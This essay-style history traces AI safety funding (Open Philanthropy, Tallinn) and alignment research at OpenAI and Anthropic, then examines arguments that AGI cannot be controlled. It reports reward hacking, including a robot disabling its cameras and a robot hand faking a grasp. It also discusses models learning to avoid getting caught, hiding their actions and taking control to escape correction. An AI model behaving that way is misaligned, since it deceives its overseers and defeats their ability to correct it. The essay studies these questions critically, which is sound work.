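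The other university grants also aimed to interest established researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017) describes Liang's grant as one of several planned for top AI researchers. Its *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) paid for about a fifth of Levine's and Dragan's time over four years, with help from four graduate students. Its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) supported the institute led by Yoshua Bengio.

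Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, and asked it for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, reviewed the papers with help from seven professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda. The reviewers judged that the five results amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

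The judgement about deep learning has held up well. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its doubts about the research, partly because those doubts might be wrong and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the problem years before almost anyone else. MIRI (2016) called the grant the largest it had ever received.

Nate Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year he planned to employ nine core researchers, up to eight supporting researchers and some other staff, and to spend anything beyond that on prizes for solving open problems. This looks like a research institute's budget, and it does not support Wei Dai's later claim that a bigger grant would have paid for an attempt to build a Friendly AI. However, it shows only what the organisation told its funder.

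A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). That is $1.25 million a year, close to the yearly amount it had refused to give before. It was still sceptical of the research, but an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. MIRI received another $2,652,500 in February 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

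### Paying for a seat at OpenAI

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Karnofsky's team offered $10 million a year for three years in general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. In return, Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI.

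Open Philanthropy justified funding OpenAI by arguing that AGI might arrive early, and that a company at the front of the field would then matter far more than any group that only studied safety. It expected a close relationship with OpenAI to produce more safety research there, make such research more respectable elsewhere, and leave Open Philanthropy better able to respond to events. It also admitted that it had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on spreading AI as widely as possible.

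The forecast that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important was correct. But the grant would do good only if Karnofsky's influence on the company outweighed any speedup from the money, and as a director he had only one vote. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI's real gain was approval, because the grant associated a respected funder of AI safety with its project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and that was still true at the end of the year.

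Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The conflict of interest remained despite the disclosure, and the three men's friendship must have made it easier to trust OpenAI. The friendship is a less convincing explanation for why MIRI received so little, because Christiano thought better of MIRI's work than the other advisers did.

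### Did money follow prestige?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in 2026 that funding for AI safety had followed prestige. Open Philanthropy's own explanations give this a good deal of support. It praised Russell's reputation throughout the field and wanted to work with companies that employed top researchers. When it increased MIRI's funding, it trusted the favourable reviewer partly because other machine learning researchers generally considered that reviewer outstanding. It also complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI safety.

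Open Philanthropy could reply that this was its aim. Young researchers were avoiding safety research because they thought it would hurt their careers, and a professor with Russell's standing could change that in a way MIRI could not. This is a strong defence of the university grants, which made up 23 per cent of the total. The defence is weaker for OpenAI, which already had prestige and used much of its money to make AI more capable.

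Relying on prestige also favoured the view that people could make AGI safe while they built it. Prestigious AI professors and companies had mostly earned their standing by making AI work better. Someone who thought AGI was impossible to control, or that people should not build it, was unlikely to have a famous laboratory.

### Tallinn's grants and his shares

Since 2019, Tallinn has made most of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several people to judge the applicants separately. Each judge estimates how much good an organisation's first dollars would do and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would fall. A computer program then lets the judges take turns spending a simulated budget on whatever each considers best, and the funders use the result as advice.

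Tallinn's method favours projects that at least one judge strongly supports. If three judges have $1 million each to allocate, and one ranks an applicant first while the other two think it worthless, the applicant can receive up to $1 million. In a majority vote it would get nothing. The method therefore depends less on an organisation's general reputation than Open Philanthropy's reviews did, although Tallinn still chooses the judges.

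In 2020 Tallinn promised that in each of the next five years he would give away at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. He gave much more than that. He reported grants of $22 million in 2021, $23 million in 2022, $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, mostly for AI safety.

Tallinn also continued to invest in the companies whose technology he feared. After investing in DeepMind, he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. A careful investor may help a founder who wants to be careful, but Tallinn has had doubts. In 2023 he told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that starting another AI company was also proliferation. That spring he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause.

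Tallinn's early investments in AI companies give him more money to donate if the companies succeed. But his investing also conflicts with his philanthropy, because an extra $124 million for a new developer makes it harder for other developers to slow down.

### How much money there was

Nobody has kept one consistent record of spending on AI safety since 2000. Sebastian Farquhar, then at the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the best early estimate, for 2014 to 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated the total for 2020, and Open Philanthropy estimated it for 2024. The next table combines these figures with some from individual organisations. The rows overlap and count different things, so they can't be added together.

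| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $0.1m | Thiel's offer to match donations to the Singularity Institute |
| 2009 | $0.5m | The Singularity Institute's budget |
| 2014 | under $2m | Farquhar's estimate for the whole field |
| 2015 | $7m | Future of Life Institute grants, for up to three years of work |
| 2017 | about $9m | Farquhar's forecast for the whole field, without the OpenAI grant |
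| 2020 | about $50m | 80,000 Hours' estimate of spending on the worst risks from AI |
| 2024 | just over $100m | Open Philanthropy's estimate of philanthropic spending |
| 2024 | $51m | Tallinn's grants to all causes |
| 2025 | about $34m | The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, mostly for AI |

Total spending on AI safety roughly doubled every two years from 2017 to 2024. In 2017, Open Philanthropy's yearly funding for OpenAI was about equal to what everyone else combined was expected to spend on safety. Most of these figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which is hard to separate from the cost of making a good product.

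Very little of the money went toward stopping AGI or finding out whether it can be controlled. None of the Open Philanthropy grants listed above had either purpose. When a few organisations began to call for a halt, they relied mainly on other donors. Vitalik Buterin's gift had made the Future of Life Institute independent, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, which was less than 2 per cent of philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024.

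Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as it began to work with more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. The largest new source of money is likely to be Anthropic's co-founders and staff. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Not all of this will go to AI safety, but even a small part could exceed everything in the table. These donors know the technology well, and many joined Anthropic because they worried about it. They would also be giving away shares that would lose much of their value if AGI were halted.

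## OpenAI, Anthropic and alignment by training and testing real systems

OpenAI, which received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, began with the belief that nobody could prevent AGI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anything could keep people from building AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation, reprints the exchange, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman.

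Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI development couldn't be stopped. Even if he was right, a new project would help only if it was more careful than the companies it hoped to beat and didn't make them hurry.

A month later, he planned to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of anything that might endanger humanity.

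The public announcement of 11 December was milder. OpenAI (2015) predicted that "in the extreme case" AI would match people at virtually every intellectual task, and said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The funders committed $1 billion. Musk had insisted on a figure far above $100 million so that OpenAI would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook.

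OpenAI also wanted to spread AI as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", as quoted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely". Greg Brockman, a co-founder, explained in 2016 that if many AI agents had similar abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This plan addresses misuse of AI but does much less about loss of control, because if nobody knows how to control an AGI, giving one to everybody multiplies the problem.

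In January 2016 someone warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger from AI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, partly agreed. He thought that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open research would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He therefore expected OpenAI to share less as it came closer to building AI, but he thought openness was right for now, partly because it attracted recruits.

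OpenAI's competition with DeepMind began before the announcement. On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. By February Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress".

### Safety problems that researchers could test

OpenAI's founders had a reason to build AGI but no particular method for controlling it. The method came from machine-learning researchers who shared MIRI's worry but doubted its mathematical approach. They thought AGI might come from scaling up existing techniques, so researchers could start studying its problems at once. They also expected progress to be gradual, which would let people make mistakes on systems too weak to do much harm.

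Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that were ready for experiments. Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and OpenAI's John Schulman were among the co-authors. They used an office cleaning robot as their example:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its cameras.
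- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people don't have time to check every item.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

None of these is easy to solve in general. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but then the robot would also try to stop other people from changing things. The designer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That can fail when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing may mean dropping it.

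Another idea is to penalise the robot for having influence. But a standard mathematical measure of influence counts how precisely an agent can control what happens, not how much its actions matter, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for no more than a light switch. The penalty might also lead a robot to smash a vase today to get rid of its power to smash it tomorrow.

Amodei and colleagues avoided stories about superintelligence because they thought these led to speculative and imprecise arguments. This helped make safety a normal subject for machine-learning researchers, as the open letter from Puerto Rico had done, but it left out the hardest part. If a robot switches off its cameras, people can see that and correct the reward, whereas the founders had worried about a system that would keep people from noticing or correcting anything.

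Other researchers thought even the practical version was too narrow. The original scheme classified accidents by where the technical design went wrong, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for what the scheme had missed.

### Prosaic alignment

Christiano made the fullest case for working with existing methods in November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean an AGI that people build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works, and gave it a chance of more than 10 per cent. His example was an automated company whose AI learns by trial and error to maximise profit. It might sell goods more cheaply than any human firm, but it might also manipulate governments and extort money from rivals. Researchers knew how to train an AI to increase a number such as profit, but not how to train it to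 do what people really want.

Shane Legg had expected safety theory to be very shaky until people understood AGI in concrete terms. Christiano replied that if prosaic AGI was plausible, they might already understand it well enough to begin. If there are four equally likely designs for AGI, and each needs its own safety method, researchers who work on one design now have a one-in-four chance of picking the right one. Waiting until the right design is known would make their work at most four times as productive, which is a modest gain compared with the years lost. The argument assumes that the true design is one of the four.

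Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because it requires ruling out every possible approach, and that nobody's argument came close. But he also said that if the problem was infeasible, this would be extremely important to know, because people would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. He doubted that AI researchers would seriously consider another path without strong evidence of infeasibility. Trying to align real systems produces such evidence slowly, since each failure counts against only one method.

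Not all of OpenAI's leaders believed in scale at first. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they couldn't build AI because they lacked key ideas, which mattered more than large computer clusters. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* reports that around 2018, after joining OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long unpublished document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute". Ngo thinks events have confirmed this view, although Amodei expected AGI to have arrived by now.

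### How RLHF works

Christiano wanted to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, because they can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this was practical. Amodei and Legg were co-authors. The method, now known as RLHF, has five steps:

1. The AI acts in a simulated world, such as a video game.
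2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one.
3. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the AI so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model.
5. The AI's new behaviour provides new clips, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model converts scores into predictions with a formula similar to the one behind chess ratings. If clip A scores a and clip B scores b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is

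P = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 73 per cent. If the person chooses B, training moves the two scores closer together to improve the prediction. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, so that not every mistaken choice would count as a real preference.

People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the AI did. On the simulated robot tasks, they made about 700 comparisons at three to five seconds each, which took under an hour. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to describe in a reward formula. Nobody had to write down the goal, which partly answered Bostrom's objection to doing so.

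However, the AI learns to get high scores from the reward model, which is not the same as doing what people want. In another OpenAI experiment, a robot hand that was learning to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Christiano and colleagues found that people had to keep giving feedback during training, because otherwise the AI learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. More feedback helps, but it can't correct errors that people don't notice.

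### Overseeing systems smarter than their overseers

Christiano never expected simple RLHF to control a superintelligence. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he says he wanted to get the basic method working so that people could build better ones on top of it. An attempt with language models in 2017 was unpromising, but Geoffrey Irving, who had just joined OpenAI, built a larger team that succeeded in 2019. By then Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike, who was still at DeepMind, had each proposed a way for people to oversee work they could not judge alone.

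Christiano proposed iterated amplification. A person who has to judge a difficult plan splits the task into smaller questions and gives them to several AI assistants. Developers then train a new AI to give the answers the whole team would give. In the next round, the person uses copies of this better AI as assistants. If every round preserves the AI's good behaviour, the process might eventually produce a system far more capable than the person and still safe.

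Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges who won. If an answer depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for six levels, the bottom level has a million claims, far too many to check. But if one of them is false, an honest debater can lead the judge to it in six steps. In Leike's version, recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained by RLHF help people evaluate the next, more capable system.

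All of these methods assume that judging work is easier than doing it, and that people can break a hard judgement into pieces they understand. Yudkowsky objected that amplification hides the difficulty in how the pieces interact, and Ngo agrees. A group of harmless assistants may form a harmful system. Debate also needs a debater who is able and willing to expose the other's lies.

OpenAI made its most ambitious attempt at alignment in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Leike. It gave the team four years to work out how to align superintelligence and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and then have many copies do most of the remaining work. The plan resembles Good's hope that people could learn from the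 machine itself how to control it.

In an experiment published that December, the team tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one by training GPT-4 on labels from a small model at the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above the model that supervised it, so it had not just copied that model's mistakes. This was encouraging, but GPT-4 had already learned much about the right answers from human writing, and it had no incentive to mislead its supervisor.

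Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team never received the 20 per cent it had been promised. Its short life is evidence that a company's promise to solve alignment can give way to other priorities, but only weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which Altman had once planned as a safeguard, had dismissed him for not being candid with it. The board reinstated him within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

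### Anthropic's case for building frontier models

Amodei had already left OpenAI by then. He had led the work there on GPT-3, a language model he trained on 10,000 of the best chips available. He did this partly for safety research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Irving remembered struggling to make the early models follow instructions and deciding, "let's just make the language models stronger". Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI, according to Ngo.

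Scaling was expensive. OpenAI says it realised it would have to change its non-profit structure to attract enough capital, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020, Amodei and his colleagues showed that a model's performance improves predictably with more computing power, data and size. This suggested that the cost of catching up with the leaders would keep rising, so anyone who wanted to start a rival had to do it soon.

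Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They distrusted Altman and thought they would take more care over safety. Hao describes the split as partly a struggle for power. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, and Moskovitz and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt also invested. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led a $580 million round, before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed later that year. Google and Amazon invested after that, and Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024.

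Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, including debate, work only on large models. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need large models to show it convincingly. Anthropic admitted that this involved a difficult trade-off, because safety research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It said it generally did not publish work on capabilities, and that it had trained its assistant Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back from the public. Ngo, who is otherwise very critical, gives the company credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT.

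Unlike most of the founders, Anthropic explicitly considered that control might be impossible. It described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, methods such as RLHF are already nearly sufficient. In intermediate ones, a large scientific effort can prevent disaster. In pessimistic ones, AI safety is "essentially unsolvable", and people must not develop very advanced AI. Anthropic said that in that case it would collect the evidence and warn others.

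This plan is more open-minded than assuming success, but as Anthropic itself pointed out, a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone builds a very powerful system. Passing tests on weaker models would then be poor evidence of safety, and a company that depends on selling its models would have a strong reason to accept that evidence anyway.

The argument also requires Anthropic to keep up with its rivals indefinitely, which makes it hard for the company to avoid adding to the danger it studies. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside the company, lists "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities" among the first things Anthropic must get right, because its safety work depends on access to frontier technology. A month after Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress, TechCrunch reported on the company's pitch to investors for a model ten times as capable as the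 best then available, costing $1 billion over 18 months.

### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

In *AI alignment topics*, a call for research proposals, Christiano asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic failed to meet this standard. In Ngo's account, they helped push all three companies toward AGI, and the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

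In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who has helped run the training programme AI Safety Camp, criticised Amodei's circle more harshly, calling them "moderate accelerationists". He argued that scaling up GPT-3 and then founding a rival to OpenAI each brought AGI so much closer that nothing else they did could make up for it.

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and released in January 2022, was a direct product of the RLHF research. That alignment research had in effect made a small model more useful than one over 100 times its size. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

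Ngo treats this as a comparison between RLHF and supervised tuning, in which a model imitates good examples. But the headline result compared InstructGPT, which had received both kinds of training, with plain GPT-3. Another result in the same study is better evidence for his point: people preferred models with RLHF to equally large ones that had only imitated examples. The researcher Beth Barnes cautioned that the people judging the results were probably too similar to those whose ratings had trained the model.

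ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and, in Ngo's words, funnelled "many billions of dollars into the field". It used ideas from InstructGPT and much of the code of WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. One member of the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman had presented WebGPT partly as alignment research, arguing that a model with access to facts would be more honest. This helped attract safety-minded researchers to the project.

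Christiano defended his part in January 2023. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, it worked as a conversational assistant, and the public had not realised how good language models already were. He argued that a version trained only on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020. Three tenths of a per cent of four years is a little over four days, which fits his estimate that powerful AI would arrive "a few days" sooner.

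Oliver Habryka was not persuaded, and in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, most of which he attributed to RLHF. Christiano replied that if people counted every important decision at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft this way, the effects would add up to far more than the total change in investment. One guess in the same discussion put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so Habryka's figure would be 2 to 5 per cent of the total, which is large for one product but not absurd.

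The critics have the better evidence on the narrow question of whether RLHF mattered to chatbots. Ngo points out that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which lacked RLHF, often behaved bizarrely. Demis Hassabis had doubted that the method would work, but after DeepMind built its own assistant, he said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

Christiano's stronger defence is that someone else would soon have done it. In his reply to Habryka, he named Schulman's team, which already specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. But Habryka had already pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory set up its own RLHF system in the two and a half years or so between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The only exception was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

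Ngo adds that the other people most likely to do it were also alignment researchers, who were telling themselves the same thing. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and persuaded it to take language models seriously. He started its first large language model, then led the work on an assistant trained with RLHF. Anthropic built a language assistant for its first paper so that it would have something to align. If all these groups had held back, RLHF would probably have come later, though companies would have had a growing commercial reason to invent it.

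Christiano also argued that delay has hidden risks. If researchers hold back now, money and attention may increase rapidly later, making progress more sudden when systems are more dangerous. He would rather the decisive training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden leap. He expects most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he would accept faster progress now in exchange for slower progress as that point approaches.

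But this argument can justify speeding up almost anything. Ngo observes that safety researchers have used it to defend better algorithms, more investment and more public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. Altman argued that building AGI sooner would avoid a dangerous surplus of chips, then tried to raise enormous sums for more chip factories. Faster progress also creates demand for hardware, as Ellen points out, so it may not use up the surplus at all.

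Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This doesn't directly contradict Christiano's estimate of a few days, because he was estimating only his own contribution. The larger criticism is of the scaling of GPT-3, which Amodei led, and defending RLHF does not answer it. Google had invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, but its leaders did not make large language models an urgent priority until ChatGPT frightened them. Hao concludes that only OpenAI could have started this race. Ngo thinks that goes too far, because computing power was getting cheaper and others would eventually have tried. Losing a few years would still be serious if, as both critics and defenders believe, alignment needed more time.

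Christiano said he found a different objection most compelling, that there had been less reason to hurry because most of the methods he hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models like GPT-3 and began to work only later. Ngo says the step beyond RLHF mostly never came, because Anthropic increasingly had AI systems do the judging instead of finding principled ways for people to check them. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research is more positive, saying in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

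### Where these founders stand in 2026

Training on human writing has given language models a good grasp of what people value, and developers have improved their safeguards from one model to the next. Some researchers are less worried as a result. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. Leike, now at Anthropic, agrees that gradual progress has helped, but told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

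Christiano, who returned to run the Alignment Research Center in 2026, says that today's systems are not aligned with what people intend. He worries that punishing a model for bad behaviour may teach it to avoid getting caught, and that a powerful model might take control to escape correction. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. Even if the methods could work, he thinks developers may apply them too badly to prevent a takeover.

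Habryka finds this too optimistic. He thinks that most current alignment work consists of adjusting rewards until a model behaves well, and that no method in use today has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano accepts that such adjustments are among the methods he means, but is more optimistic than Habryka that they will help.

His own backup plan is to explain how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour, well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. He gives his centre about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He still thinks his 2016 essay predicted today's AI well, but regrets putting too little weight on scientific understanding.

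Irving has moved further from the companies. *What just happened?* records him saying that he thought the arguments for doing safety work inside them were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He went to the British government's AI Security Institute, and in June 2026 its alignment researchers and the research group Timaeus launched a non-profit called Sequent. Clark reports in *Import AI 461* that Sequent thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that alignment may not be ready. Sequent considers the companies' methods "essentially reactive", because they fix failures without explaining when the next will come. It wants to raise $100 million to $150 million to look for reasons to trust a system before anyone builds it. Ideally, it would like a proof of safety, but it expects to settle for much less.

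Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who wrote that report, agrees that people need better methods before AI systems begin to build their successors. Anthropic says it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness, including on alignment. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent.

Transformer reports that Amodei also expects trouble to be most likely as AI becomes more powerful than people, because it can then do far more, including hiding its actions. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on learning from real systems, since the most important evidence may come only when mistakes are hardest to correct.

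Amodei has come to want more time, and in September 2026 he called for a slowdown. Altman supported the call. His support was consistent with his view that nobody can stop AI, because Amodei was asking only to slow it down.

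## The argument that AGI cannot be controlled

Christiano allowed that prosaic alignment might be infeasible. A few people go further and argue that nobody can control an AGI, however it is built. The best known is Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he complained that all AI safety research assumes people can control highly capable machines, although nobody has rigorously shown this. He argued that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't of a known unsolvable kind before investing in solving it.

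Yampolskiy thought his paper was the first devoted entirely to whether the control problem can be solved, but a few others had already asked this. In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) had also noticed that Bostrom describes many methods that might control a superintelligence but gives no separate reason to think that humans can solve the problem at all.

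### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- **Explicit control:** the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control:** it stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- **Aligned control:** it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
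- **Delegated control:** it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

He argues that none of these gives people both safety and control, so humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both." Explicit control fails because someone can give the order "Disobey!", which a machine can obey only by disobeying. Delegated control leaves people with no say. His main example is Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would act on the wishes of a wiser, imaginary humanity whose values today's people might reject. The other two kinds are compromises.

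The "Disobey!" paradox shows only that no machine can carry out every possible order. A machine that replies "I can't do that" and waits for another order is still under control in any useful sense. The conflict between safety and control is more serious, but people often accept compromises between the two. A patient, for example, lets a surgeon make decisions during an operation and can still refuse the next operation. Yampolskiy himself acknowledges that a system that trades some capability for some control could be very beneficial, with limited risk.

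He rejects partial safety because his worst case is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself and might kill everyone with a single mistake. Even a small risk adds up over time. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to about 1 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 10,000 years. Whether that counts as control depends on how much risk people will accept and for how long, since a standard of 100 per cent safety would mean that people don't control aircraft either.

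Other impossibility arguments also set a very high standard for control. Yampolskiy borrows an argument from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. A thermostat reacts only after a room has become too warm or too cold, so it can never keep the temperature perfectly constant, but it still keeps the room comfortable. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as both fully predicting what an AI will do and making it always meet safety requirements. Programmers can ensure that a strong chess program never makes an illegal move, even though nobody can predict every move it will make.

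Rudnick tries to prove from definitions alone that no human can limit a superintelligence. The first premise is that a superintelligence is more intelligent than any human, and the second is that anyone who can limit a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. Rudnick applies the second premise only to superintelligences because a fungus can control the muscles of ants, which are more intelligent than it is. This restriction avoids the counterexample but makes the premise almost the same as the conclusion.

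### What the halting problem rules out

The best mathematical argument comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. It relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The new proof has five steps:

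1. Suppose someone has a checker that can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T that does its calculations in isolation, so that running it harms nobody.
3. Write a second program that runs T and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. The second program harms people only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible. The checker therefore cannot exist.

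For example, T might search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. A perfect harm checker could settle the conjecture just by inspecting the second program.

The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that works on all possible programs. To control an AGI, people need just one program that they can show to be safe. Alfonseca and his co-authors unintentionally illustrate the difference when they discuss "busy beavers", the tiny programs that write the most symbols before stopping. No general procedure can identify them, but people can settle particular cases. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best five-state program then known, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, could be beaten, because about 40 rivals were unresolved. In 2024 an online group of volunteers resolved the remaining cases and proved that it could not.

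The result also depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. Their control system must block a program when there is reason to expect harm and allow it otherwise. The theorem does not rule out a more cautious system that blocks every program it can't prove harmless, though such a system would reject many useful programs.

Alfonseca and his co-authors reply that proofs of safety work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't follow from the halting problem. Researchers have proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct, even though it is written in C, a general-purpose language. In 2025 Melo and colleagues argued in *Scientific Reports* that machines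 guaranteed to halt would avoid the undecidability. The harder problem, which Russell and Tegmark pointed out in 2015, is that nobody can define "harm" precisely enough for a proof.

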